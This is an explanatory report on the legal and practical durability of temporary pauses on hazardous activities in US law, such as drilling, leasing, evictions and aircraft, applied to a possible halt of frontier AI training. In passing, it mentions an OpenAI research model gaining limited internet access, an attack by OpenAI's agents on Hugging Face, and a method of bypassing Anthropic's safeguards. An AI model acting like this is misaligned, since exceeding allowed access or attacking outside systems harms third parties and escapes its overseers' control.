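# Temporary pauses on hazardous activities: how they survive in court, why they are lifted early, and what this means for frontier AI training

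## What a time-limited pause is and how it can end

A time-limited pause is a halt to an activity that is meant to end on a set date or once a stated condition is met, after which the activity may resume. Governments have paused oil drilling, passenger aircraft and road-building in national forests, and in September 2026 members of the US Congress proposed a pause for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Suppose a government halted frontier AI training, the computing work that produces and improves those systems, for six months. A court might strike down the halt in the first few weeks. The halt could also survive every lawsuit and still end in the third month because the officials who ordered it had changed their minds or lost an election.

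### Pauses, bans, licences and recalls

The congressional proposal contains both a pause and a ban. Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 in the House on 24 September, a day after Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a Senate counterpart. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would halt work on systems that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. This is a pause with an end condition but no end date. The bill would also outlaw artificial superintelligence, which includes AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields. That provision is a ban because the drafters do not plan for the activity to resume.

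A licence requirement differs from both, because the activity stays lawful for anyone who obtains approval. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, for example, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) contrasts it with the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, under which the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The SAFE draft would also let a federal testing body limit how fast the capabilities of frontier models grow. Such a limit is closer to pacing, under which work continues more slowly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level arrives in a country.

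A recall applies to products that people already own, and it need not take them out of use. When the US road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over the Autosteer feature in 2023, the fix was an over-the-air software update, and every car stayed on the road (Perez 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

Officials can also impose a de facto pause by withholding the permits or decisions that an activity needs, without issuing an order. A company may find this harder to fight than a formal halt, because it has no order to challenge and has to ask a court to make the agency decide.

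### Who can challenge a pause and who can end it

A pause can rest on a statute, an agency's order, a condition attached to public money, a court order or a promise. The source largely determines who can challenge the pause and who can lift it. The table shows the usual position in the United States.

| Source of the pause | Who can challenge it in court | Who can end it early, apart from a court that finds it unlawful |
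|---|---|---|
| Statute | Those it harms, mainly on constitutional grounds | The legislature, by repeal |
| Agency order | Those it harms, under the laws that govern the agency | The agency, often under new leadership, or the legislature |
| Funding condition | Those who receive or seek the money | The funder |
| Court order | The party it binds, by appeal | The court that issued it, or a higher court |
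| Voluntary promise | Usually nobody | Whoever made the promise |

US courts hear a case only from a plaintiff with standing, meaning one who has suffered an injury that the defendant caused and that a favourable ruling would probably redress. An association of timber companies and an advocacy group sued over the Forest Service's pause on new roads in many unroaded parts of the national forests, which took effect in March 1999. The trial judge dismissed the suit because neither had standing, as the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, recounts in *Wyoming Timber Industry Association v. United States Forest Service* (2001). In the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), the case on the deepwater drilling pause, the plaintiffs had standing although they sued as suppliers of support services to the offshore industry, not as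 oil companies. If courts took the same view of AI, chip makers or data-centre owners might be able to challenge a training pause that the AI developers themselves had accepted.

Perez describes how much agencies differ in what they may order on their own. A US workplace-safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor must ask a district court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator may issue its own order when a lawsuit is impracticable, but for no more than sixty days. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a whole type of aircraft immediately, and courts review the decision only afterwards.

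A funding condition applies only to those who take the money, so it can stop a university laboratory that depends on grants but would do much less to a company like Anthropic. The maker of the Claude models raised $81 billion in its stock-market debut in November 2026, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Later that month, Anthropic voluntarily postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, a judgment that Anthropic alone makes.

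Some halts are partly ordered and partly voluntary. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, in a directive it never published. Perez writes that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, a much wider halt than the government had ordered. The government had acted because of a method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards. After Anthropic trained a filter against that method, access returned in stages, the last on 1 July.

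### The ways a pause ends

A pause can end as planned when it reaches its expiry date, when its end condition is met, or when a permanent rule replaces it. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded Boeing 787s until operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. It took a similar approach to the 737 MAX, which it grounded in 2019. The forest-road pause was to last until the Forest Service adopted a new road policy or for 18 months, whichever came first. The 18 months ran out on 1 September 2000. More than four months later, the government published a permanent rule that restricted timber harvesting as well as roads.

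A pause can also end early if the body that imposed it lifts it, a legislature repeals the statute behind it, or a court forbids officials to enforce it. In a withdrawal and reissue, an agency that expects to lose in court cancels its order and issues a very similar one, so the halt continues even though the first order has ended. The Interior Department did this in July 2010, twenty days after a judge had blocked its six-month pause on deepwater drilling, and the second order had the same end date as the first. The practice has some legal support. The D.C. Circuit (1984), the appeals court that hears many cases against federal agencies, treated it as settled that an agency may replace a defective rule with a new one, even while the old rule is under appeal.

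A pause can be durable in two senses. Legal durability is how well it withstands challenge in court for as long as it was meant to last. Practical durability is whether the activity in fact stays halted for that long. The first drilling order had poor legal durability, but the government kept a halt in force on paper by replacing it. The opposite can also happen, because a ruling that an agency may halt an activity does not oblige the agency to keep it halted. The permanent forest rule was due to take effect on 13 March 2001, but after a new president took office in January, the government delayed it by at least sixty days, although no court had ordered it to.

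### What courts do with a short pause

Most lawsuits against a federal agency's pause rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how US agencies make decisions. The judge reviews the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency considered, rather than holding a trial on whether the activity is dangerous. If there is no reasoned link between that evidence and the decision, the decision is "arbitrary and capricious" under the Act, and the court will normally set it aside. An agency therefore has to assemble its reasons before it acts. In the Fifth Circuit's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), an appeal in the drilling litigation, Judge Dennis argued in dissent that a trial judge in such a case works like an appeals court, because the whole dispute is a question of law.

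Full court review can easily outlast the pause. Challengers therefore ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that forbids or compels conduct until the judge decides the case. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), the court considers whether the challenger is likely to win the case, whether the challenger is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, whether the balance of hardships favours the challenger, and whether an injunction would serve the public interest. A mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough.

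*Winter* was about a court-ordered pause. Environmental plaintiffs argued that the Navy should have prepared an environmental impact statement before its latest training exercises off southern California, and a district court barred the use of one type of sonar in the exercises. According to the Supreme Court's summary of the case, an appeals court found that order too broad. The Supreme Court later struck two provisions from the injunction. So the same four factors apply whether an industry wants a government's pause suspended or campaigners want a court to impose one. An AI developer trying to get a pause suspended would probably rely on irreparable harm. Amodei calls even a six-week delay "substantial", arguing that US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That argument is weaker against a pause that binds every US developer at once, since they could then lose ground only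 to companies abroad.

Often the pause ends first, and then the doctrine of mootness usually ends the case. Federal courts may decide only live disputes. If something happens during an appeal that leaves the court unable to grant any effective remedy, it has to dismiss the appeal. The timber companies sued in April 1999 and lost on standing in January 2000. The road pause expired that September, and in March 2001 the Tenth Circuit dismissed their appeal as moot. The companies objected that the expired rule was still hurting them, because timber sales remained postponed. The judges answered that the test is whether a remedy is still available, and nobody can cancel a rule that has already lapsed. A pause of 18 months had come and gone without either court ruling on whether it was lawful. (A claim for money is different, since a court can award compensation after a halt is over.)

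The law has two exceptions meant to stop defendants from escaping judgment in this way. The "voluntary cessation" exception keeps a case alive when a defendant drops the challenged conduct but might resume it. The other exception covers conduct "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The action must be too short to litigate fully, and the same plaintiff must have reason to expect it again. The timber companies invoked both exceptions and failed. The court reasoned that the Forest Service could not easily repeat the expired rule, and that if the permanent rule had the same defects, it would last long enough for a full court challenge.

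The exceptions are easier to use when the government reissues an order it has withdrawn. In 1993 the Supreme Court refused to dismiss a challenge to an ordinance that Jacksonville, Florida, had repealed and replaced with a similar one. The Eastern District of Louisiana relied on that case when it let the drilling suit continue, noting that the Interior Secretary had announced within hours of losing his first order that he intended to issue a second. The judge worried that agencies could otherwise manipulate the courts' jurisdiction by withdrawing and reissuing orders. Yet the Fifth Circuit, which was reviewing only the injunction, dismissed the government's appeal as moot on 29 September 2010, four months after the original order. Judge Dennis objected that the court had a record of almost 4,000 pages and everything it needed to decide whether the order was lawful.

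Timing would therefore matter a great deal for a six-month pause on AI training. If the first judge refused an injunction, the pause could well expire before a higher court ruled on it. If the judge granted one, training could restart within weeks, and the government might never get a final ruling that it had been right.

### Which parts of AI training a pause could cover

Frontier AI training is a series of stages, and a pause may cover only some of them. In pretraining, a new model acquires its basic capabilities by training on a very large body of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Developers also fine-tune models, making smaller adjustments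 for particular purposes. They evaluate the models, run them inside the company (running a trained model is called inference), and eventually release them.

The halts of 2026 applied to different stages of AI development. Anthropic's delay applies to the pretraining of one flagship model. Its smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei concedes will make up for part of the lost time. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* specifies that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference. The House bill goes further than either company did, because it would bar anyone from training, modifying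 or fine-tuning a system above its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or deploying such a system if it was still unreleased.

These choices affect how much a pause would stop. If a government halted only pretraining, developers could spend the six months improving their existing models through reinforcement learning. If it halted only training above a compute threshold, meaning a set total number of operations used in training, developers could keep working just below the threshold. Such a pause might remain legally in force for its full term while AI capabilities continued to rise.

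### Why the known cases give no base rate

Lawyers and historians discuss a hand-picked set of pauses. These cases can show how pauses fail and what has helped some last, but not what share of all pauses reach their planned end. Pauses that went to court leave published opinions, while a pause that everyone accepted until it expired may leave little more than a notice in an official journal. A collection built from court rulings will therefore make pauses look more contested than they usually are.

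Historical memory has a different bias, which may hide cases of restraint. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas lists dozens of technologies that states or companies delayed or abandoned, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. He warns that this may be an undercount, because only documented cases are visible and people remember failures of arms control better than weapons that nobody built. Most of his examples are open-ended restraint rather than pauses with an end date. Perez comes closer to a systematic count, and found that nobody stopped the AI system in roughly 80 percent of 1,213 incidents of AI harm. But two language models classified the incidents, and the figure measures how often anyone intervened, not how long a planned halt lasts.

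Motives are also hard to establish afterward. Maas notes that when a state gives up a technology because of its risks, later observers tend to assume the technology would never have worked. Similarly, officials who end a pause early will usually cite new safety measures, and the public record may not show whether they acted because of those measures or because of the cost of the halt.

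## Whether the body that orders a pause has the power to do so

A US agency has only the powers Congress has given it, and a president can act only under a statute or the Constitution. People who challenge a pause therefore often begin by arguing that whoever ordered it had no power to do so. They don't have to dispute the danger, because an order without legal authority is unlawful however serious the hazard. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's wartime seizure of the steel mills, even though the government believed the seizure was necessary to avert a national catastrophe.

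Lack of power is also harder to fix than other defects. An agency that loses because it explained itself badly can reissue the order with a better explanation, but one that lacks the power must find another statute or wait for Congress to pass one.

### Powers written for stopping

Congress has written some powers specifically for halting dangerous activities. Section 46105 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Regulations and orders*, gives the FAA its power to ground aircraft. An ordinary FAA order takes effect after a reasonable time. But if the FAA Administrator is "of the opinion" that an air safety emergency requires immediate action, the Administrator can issue an order that takes effect at once, without notice or the Administrative Procedure Act's usual procedures. The Administrator must then immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency.

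The FAA used this power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people. The emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), relied on new information from the wreckage and better satellite tracking data, which showed "some similarities" between the two flights and raised the possibility of a shared cause. The FAA did not claim to know why the aircraft had crashed. The order had no end date and would stay in force until the Administrator found that the emergency no longer required it. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The FAA lifted the order 20 months later. By then it had determined that the accidents had a common cause (FAA, 2020), and a separate directive listed the corrections each aircraft needed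 before it could fly again.

An airline could have argued in court that there was no emergency, but it could hardly have argued that Congress never meant the FAA to ground aircraft.

The Secretary of Transportation has a similar power over railways under the U.S. Code's *Emergency authority*, and can keep an order in force for as long as the emergency lasts. The order must describe the unsafe condition and explain how a railway can obtain relief. For pipelines, Congress expanded the regulator's emergency powers and required it to write procedures for using them. Under those procedures (PHMSA 2019), the federal pipeline safety agency can issue an emergency order without advance notice, but only when an unsafe condition or practice is, or is causing, an imminent hazard. These powers allow officials to order drastic measures, but each covers only one industry. Congress has enacted no equivalent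 for AI, as Perez points out.

### The pause on oil and gas leases

The 2021 pause on new federal oil and gas leases had no such statute behind it. A lease gives a company the right to explore for oil or gas in a particular area and to produce what it finds. On 27 January 2021, President Biden signed an executive order directing the Interior Secretary to pause new leases on public lands and in offshore waters until the department had reviewed its leasing practices. The order set no end date for the pause. Companies could keep working under leases they already held.

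Two statutes limited the department's power to pause lease sales. Under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the department sells offshore leases according to a five-year programme, and it can make significant changes to the programme only by repeating the process that produced it. Under the Mineral Leasing Act, the department must hold onshore sales at least quarterly in each state where eligible land is available. The department nevertheless called off Lease Sale 257, in the Gulf of Mexico, a month before it was due, giving the president's order as its only reason. It also stopped preparing a sale in Alaska's Cook Inlet and postponed onshore sales in several states.

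Louisiana and twelve other states sued in March 2021, arguing that they would lose revenue. On 15 June Judge Terry Doughty, of the federal district court for western Louisiana, issued a nationwide preliminary injunction. According to Jones Day's *Preliminary Injunction Issued Preventing Ban on New Federal Oil and Gas Leases* (2021), he relied on an earlier ruling that a president could not cancel a previous withdrawal of offshore areas from leasing, and reasoned that a president probably could not pause offshore leasing either. The comparison is not very close, because the president in the earlier case wanted to reopen waters to drilling, whereas the Act expressly allows a president to close unleased waters by withdrawing them. In 2021 an appeals court also vacated the earlier ruling.

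The pause held up poorly in court, but its practical effect in the Gulf continued long after the injunction. The day after the ruling, analysts told S&P Global (2021) that the administration might keep leasing to a minimum by other means. By August the department had still not rescheduled the Gulf sale, Lease Sale 257, and the states asked the judge to compel it to do so. The department took bids in November. In January 2022, a judge in Washington cancelled the sale because the department had violated the law on environmental reviews, and the government chose not to appeal. Fourteen months after the injunction, the department had issued no leases from the sale.

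In *State of Louisiana v. Biden* (2022), the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction on 17 August without deciding whether the pause was lawful. Judge Doughty had forbidden officials to implement "the Pause" but had not said exactly what it was. The government thought he meant the executive order, while the states thought he meant an unwritten policy. Federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden conduct in reasonable detail, and the appeal judges could not review an agency's action without knowing which action the injunction concerned. Challengers may therefore find an unwritten pause harder to stop than a published one, because they must first persuade a judge to define it.

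Judge Doughty issued a permanent injunction the next day. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Memorandum Ruling* (2022) held that only Congress could pause the leasing process. The department could cancel a sale because of a problem with that sale, but it could not stop selling eligible leases during a general review. The government pointed out that the president had ordered the pause only "to the extent consistent with applicable law". The judge answered that there was no lawful way to carry out the order, and that courts could never review an executive order if this phrase were enough to protect it. He also found that the agencies had skipped public comment and given no reasons beyond the order itself. This time he limited the injunction to the thirteen states that had sued, because they had no standing to contest cancelled sales elsewhere.

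Two days earlier, on 16 August 2022, Biden had signed the Inflation Reduction Act, which directed the department to issue the leases from Lease Sale 257 and set deadlines for the Cook Inlet sale and two more sales in the Gulf. Congress had overridden the pause for those sales, whatever the courts decided about the president's powers.

Judge Doughty's ruling is limited evidence about pauses in general. It is the decision of one trial judge, and the Fifth Circuit had not decided whether the government had the authority to pause leasing. The leasing statutes also required the government to sell leases, so a pause meant neglecting a duty. No comparable law requires the government to let companies train AI models. But to halt private activity, a government needs a law that allows it to forbid that activity.

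### The eviction moratorium

The Supreme Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) concerned a halt of this second kind. In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress banned evictions from federally supported housing for 120 days. After that ban expired, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed a wider one covering all rented homes in the country. Landlords who broke it risked a fine of up to $250,000 and a year in jail. The CDC's ban was due to end on 31 December 2020, but Congress extended it by a month, and the CDC then extended it three more times, to the end of July 2021.

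The CDC relied on a 1944 statute that lets it make regulations it judges necessary to prevent disease from spreading between states. The statute's next sentence gives examples, including fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of contaminated articles, and ends with "other measures". The agency had generally used this power to quarantine infected people and to ban the sale of animals that carried disease, such as small turtles with salmonella.

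In May 2021 a district court ruled that the statute did not authorise the moratorium, but it stayed (suspended) its judgment while the government appealed. The landlords asked the Supreme Court to lift the stay and lost by five votes to four in June. The moratorium expired on 31 July, and the CDC reimposed it three days later for counties with substantial or high transmission of the virus. On 26 August the Supreme Court lifted the stay, with three justices dissenting, and the moratorium ended.

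The majority thought the examples in the statute showed what kind of measure Congress had in mind. Fumigation and quarantine act directly on a disease, while evictions spread it to other states only if some of the evicted tenants move there while infected. The justices also considered how much power the CDC was claiming. Between 6 and 17 million tenants were at risk of eviction, and Congress had provided nearly $50 billion in rental assistance, which the justices treated as a rough measure of the economic impact. They asked whether a statute that covered all this would also let the CDC order free grocery deliveries to the homes of the sick.

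The eviction moratorium is only partly comparable with other pauses, because it halted an ordinary legal process whose connection with disease was indirect. An agency that halted an activity because it was itself dangerous could better defend the connection between its order and the harm. States also mainly govern landlord and tenant law, which gave the justices another reason to require clear authorisation from Congress. But their way of reading the statute applies to any agency that claims a large power under general language. A national halt to AI training would bind far fewer people than the eviction ban, but developers could still argue that its economic effects were too large for Congress to have authorised it in vague terms.

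### Clear authority and the end of deference

The argument from size is known as the major questions doctrine, a name the Supreme Court adopted in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. Under it, courts expect Congress to speak clearly if it wants an agency to exercise powers of vast economic and political significance. An ambiguous statute is not enough, even if the agency's reading of it is plausible.

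In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court weakened agencies further by telling judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. Since 1984, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading. Congress can still leave a decision to an agency's discretion, and the court then checks that the agency has stayed within its limits. Congress made what counts as an emergency depend on the FAA Administrator's opinion, so the FAA should keep some freedom to decide that. The CDC's statute also refers to the agency's judgment, but this did not help the CDC because the dispute was about which kinds of measure the statute covered.

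Defenders of broad emergency powers reply that legislators deliberately use general words because they cannot foresee every measure a crisis will require. Justice Breyer's dissent in the eviction case found some support for this view in the text and history of the 1944 statute. He noted that the statute allows quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than eviction limits do. Health officials had restricted the removal of sick tenants during the influenza outbreak of 1920. And when Congress extended the CDC's moratorium in December 2020, it cited the section of the statute the agency relied on and did not object. Breyer also thought that judges were poorly equipped to second-guess the CDC during a fast-moving pandemic. In June, fewer than 20 percent of counties would have met the conditions of the later order, but by late August more than 90 percent did.

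The majority answered in part that Congress had known for weeks that a further extension would almost certainly need new legislation, and had not passed any. This answer would be much less convincing in the first days of an emergency, before legislators could respond. But the aviation, railway and pipeline laws show that Congress can grant strong emergency powers in advance once it recognises that an industry is dangerous.

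### Whether a short pause needs less authority

A court may review a legally doubtful pause even if it is brief. In the leasing case, the government argued that it had only postponed sales, so there was no final decision to review. Judge Doughty disagreed, holding that even a temporary measure is final if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. He cited, among others, a case in which a Texas court had reviewed a 100-day pause on deportations.

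A short duration did help the CDC once, but only by delaying the remedy. When the landlords first reached the US Supreme Court, in June 2021, Justice Kavanaugh agreed with them that the moratorium was unlawful. He still cast the deciding vote to leave it in place, because the CDC planned to end it in a few weeks and that time would help officials distribute rental assistance in a more orderly way. He warned that the CDC would need clear and specific authorisation from Congress to continue the moratorium past July.

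The CDC's final order was also short, due to expire on 3 October, and narrower than the earlier ones, but it still failed in court. The majority noted that landlords' losses had grown while the government had gained three more months to distribute rental assistance, so the case for waiting had weakened.

Even so, the eviction moratorium remained in force for most of the sixteen weeks between the district court's ruling against it and the Supreme Court's final decision. If a six-month pause on AI training survived on doubtful authority in the same way, a six-month extension would be much harder to defend, because the higher courts would have had more time to rule and Congress would have had time to legislate.

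## How US courts test the reasons for a pause

An agency that has the power to halt an activity still has to give good reasons for using that power. The Interior Department clearly had some power to halt offshore drilling in 2010. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act required it to write rules for suspending operations that threaten serious, irreparable or immediate harm to people, wildlife, property or the environment. But a judge blocked the department's first six-month pause on deepwater drilling after 25 days because he found its explanation inadequate.

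### What makes a decision arbitrary

The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety. An agency's decision is normally arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be explained by its expertise. The agency lost that case because it had not considered an obvious alternative.

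A judge who applies this test may not replace the agency's judgment with their own or fill gaps in its reasoning, and explanations that government lawyers devise after a lawsuit has begun don't count. But courts will uphold a badly explained decision if they can reasonably make out how the agency reached it. Individual judges therefore have a lot of discretion in deciding whether an explanation is merely unclear or missing.

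### The first drilling pause

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a BP well in almost 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers. Oil poured from the well for nearly three months. Ten days after the explosion, President Obama gave Interior Secretary Ken Salazar 30 days to report on what further precautions offshore drilling needed. Salazar stopped processing permits for new offshore wells in the meantime.

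His report came out on 27 May. Its executive summary recommended a six-month pause on permits for new wells drilled from floating rigs, and an immediate halt at the 33 wells those rigs were already drilling in the Gulf. Salazar ordered both the next day in a one-page memorandum. On 30 May his department told companies that the pause covered water deeper than 500 feet.

The summary also stated that seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed the recommendations. Five of them, and three other experts the department had consulted, publicly objected that they had never agreed to a blanket pause. The draft they reviewed had recommended a six-month halt only for exploratory wells in water deeper than 1,000 feet. In a later appeal, *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, Judge Leslie Southwick (2013) recounted a finding by the department's inspector general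 that White House officials had inappropriately modified the report after the peer review, although nobody attributed wrongdoing to the department itself.

### Why the judge blocked it

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply vessels for deepwater rigs, sued on 7 June in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, and dozens of other companies joined the suit. Judge Martin Feldman held a hearing two weeks later and granted a preliminary injunction the next day, 22 June (*Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, 2010).

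Feldman's main objection was that the department had halted all the rigs on evidence about one. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. The report dealt with the Deepwater Horizon and BP, and did not analyse the danger at the other 33 wells. Most of the rigs working there had passed a government inspection after the explosion. The report itself counted only about three blowouts since 1969, none of them in the Gulf.

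He also found no sign that Salazar had considered a narrower measure, such as suspending work on each rig until it met the new safety requirements. The department's regulations seemed to provide for such measures, because they allowed it to suspend all or part of a single lease.

The department also did not explain the length or scope of the pause. The report did not estimate how long its safety measures would take, and it described many of them as ready for immediate use. It discussed the special risks of drilling below 1,000 feet but never mentioned the 500-foot cutoff. The cutoff had a sensible basis, because drillers need floating rigs in water deeper than about 500 feet, but the department did not give that reason when it issued the order.

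Feldman's main objection is more open to dispute than the others. One accident does not show that every rig is dangerous, but rigs may share weaknesses. The department's records included tests of shear rams, the blades meant to cut the drill pipe and help seal a well during a blowout. On three of the six rigs tested, the rams failed to cut their samples. Feldman couldn't see how such tests supported a halt at 500 feet. Six rigs are a small sample, but the result was at least some evidence of a risk common to the industry. Salazar's memorandum, however, had not relied on it.

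Feldman also counted it against the government that nobody yet fully knew why the Deepwater Horizon had failed. The FAA was also unsure of the cause when it grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, but it could point to some similarities between two crashes of that aircraft. If the US government halted every AI laboratory after an incident at one of them, it would need a comparable link between the laboratories. Perez describes one such incident, the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

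To get an injunction, the companies also had to show irreparable harm. Some had already lost contracts, and Feldman thought further losses of business and jobs were inevitable. He accepted that a well-reasoned suspension could justify these losses, but not one that was probably unlawful.

### An injunction that restarted no drilling

The government asked the Fifth Circuit to stay the injunction during its appeal. On 8 July the court refused by two votes to one, because the government had not shown that anyone was likely to resume drilling before the appeal was over. The government could ask again if a rig began drilling or was about to.

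The companies had good reason to wait. On the day of the injunction, Salazar announced that he would issue a new order within days. Southwick describes a meeting on 28 June at which industry representatives asked whether drilling could resume, and a senior official answered that the department intended to impose a second pause. A drilling company's general counsel who was there took this to mean that restarting work was not worth the cost.

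So the injunction had lifted the legal prohibition, but drilling stayed halted. A deepwater driller needs time and money to restart, and will hesitate to spend either if a new halt may come within weeks. The government lost its appeal for a stay because drilling was still halted, which also helps explain why the loss did it little practical harm.

### The second pause

On 12 July Salazar withdrew the first order and issued a second in a 22-page memorandum. It defined the pause by the type of rig and blowout preventer (the device on top of a well meant to seal it in an emergency) rather than by water depth. In practice it covered the same rigs, and it had the same end date, 30 November.

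Government lawyers argued that the second pause was a new decision because it rested on new evidence, including 618 documents created after 28 May and totaling more than 6,000 pages. The companies replied that these pages made up at most 22 percent of the new record, and that Salazar could have made nearly every statement in the second memorandum when he issued the first. On 1 September, Judge Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found the companies more persuasive and refused to dismiss their suit. He did not decide whether the second pause was lawful. Other companies, led by the drilling contractor Ensco, were challenging it in a separate case.

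An agency that loses because of poor reasoning may reach the same result again with better reasoning, as the Supreme Court established in *SEC v. Chenery* in 1947. *Regulation of Offshore Drilling After the BP Spill* (Feinberg, 2011) describes two limits on this. If a court is already reviewing the decision, the agency should first ask the court to send it back. The agency must also consider the problem afresh rather than collect arguments for a result it has already chosen. Feinberg, who was Ensco's lead lawyer, argues that Salazar broke both rules. Salazar had announced the outcome a week before his department reopened its record on 29 June.

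The first of these limits is less firm than Feinberg suggests. Judge Feldman agreed that Salazar should have asked for permission, but found no authority for treating the withdrawal as invalid without it. The judges in the later appeal did not settle the point, noting that each side could cite precedents.

Feinberg also thought that the second order was poorly reasoned. Several of the experts who had reviewed the department's report in May gave their own recommendations to Salazar and other officials in June, and warned that a long halt could increase the danger. Crews would have to stop partway through a well and return to it later, which is riskier than drilling continuously. The best rigs and the most experienced workers might leave the Gulf. The country would eventually import more oil by tanker, and tankers had spilled more oil in US waters than offshore platforms had. According to Feinberg,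 the department's analysis did not mention any of this.

He adds that the order banned some work that the department's own experts considered as safe as work it allowed. Companies could not drill a new well into a known reservoir, for example, but they could carry out workovers, which are major repairs to existing wells. If he is right, these would be serious defects under *State Farm*, because the agency would have ignored an important aspect of the problem and contradicted its own evidence. But he was an advocate for one side, and no court ruled on his claims. Salazar lifted the pause seven weeks early, on 12 October, the day further written arguments were due in Ensco's case.

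### The contempt finding and its reversal

Hornbeck asked Judge Feldman to hold the department in contempt of court for evading the injunction. He did so in February 2011 and later awarded the company about $530,000 in legal fees and costs. He reasoned that imposing a second pause was not enough on its own for contempt, because the department claimed to have corrected the faults in its decision-making. He relied on the department's failure to ask the court to return the matter to it, its repeated public promises to restore the pause, and its messages to the industry. Courthouse News quoted his finding that each step the government took after the injunction "showcases its defiance".

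The Fifth Circuit reversed the contempt finding by two votes to one, in a final opinion of April 2013. A party is in contempt only if it violates a clear and specific order. Feldman had prohibited the department from enforcing the May order and the notice that put it into effect, but not from issuing a new order, even an identical one. Southwick, writing for the majority, agreed that the department had intended from the start to get around the injunction. He thought a more broadly worded injunction would have given Hornbeck a better case.

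The reason for the injunction mattered as well. Hornbeck had also argued that a six-month halt to all deepwater drilling exceeded the department's powers under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, but Feldman did not rule on that argument. A second order could not have given the department a power it lacked, and Southwick remarked that "this would be a very different case" if Feldman had blocked the pause on that ground.

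Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented. She thought the majority had given too little weight to the trial judge's findings, and that the result might encourage parties to look for creative ways around court orders. That second concern is reasonable, because reissuing the order let the department keep drilling halted for three more months. The department paid none of the legal costs Feldman had awarded, and it never had to defend either pause through to a final judgment.

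### The permits that did not come

Lifting the pause did not restart drilling either. Salazar's October memorandum required each operator to show that it could quickly obtain equipment for containing a blowout, but did not specify what equipment would be enough. According to Feinberg, the first deepwater operation resumed only in late February 2011, more than four and a half months later. The pause was meant partly to give the department time to write new safety requirements, but the department had not finished them.

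Ensco's lawsuit became a challenge to this de facto pause. Judge Feldman let the claim proceed because the company complained about specific applications rather than asking him to supervise the whole permit system (*ENSCO Offshore Company v. Salazar et al*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2011). He held that the Administrative Procedure Act and the offshore drilling statute required the department to decide each application within a reasonable time.

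Feldman refused an injunction on 13 January 2011 but changed his mind on 17 February and gave the department 30 days to grant or deny five permits. "Not acting at all is not a lawful option," he wrote, as Courthouse News reported. Ensco had applied for four of the five permits during the pause. Before the accident, the department had processed drilling permits in about two weeks, according to *Judge orders BOEMRE to act on Ensco drilling applications* (Snow, 2011).

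The first operation resumed within two weeks of this ruling, but the ruling may not have been the cause, since companies had also been waiting for the containment requirements. In March Feldman added three more applications to his order. By May the department had granted three of the nine applications in the lawsuit and argued that the dispute was over because it was issuing permits again. According to Fox News' *Judge orders action on 6 Gulf drilling permits*, Feldman disagreed and gave the department 30 days to act on the other six.

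A court can therefore end a de facto pause, but slowly. The company had to wait until the delay on particular applications became unreasonable before it could sue over them. The judge then only ordered the department to decide, and it could still have refused the permits.

Ensco won on another point in October 2010, a week after the formal pause ended. In June the department had imposed ten new safety measures through a notice to oil companies. Feldman ruled that it should first have published them as a proposed rule and invited public comment, as the Administrative Procedure Act usually requires. An agency can seek an exception for good cause, but Feinberg notes that the department had not tried to. Companies may therefore be able to challenge the conditions for resuming an activity even after the pause is over.

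### How many jobs the drilling pause cost

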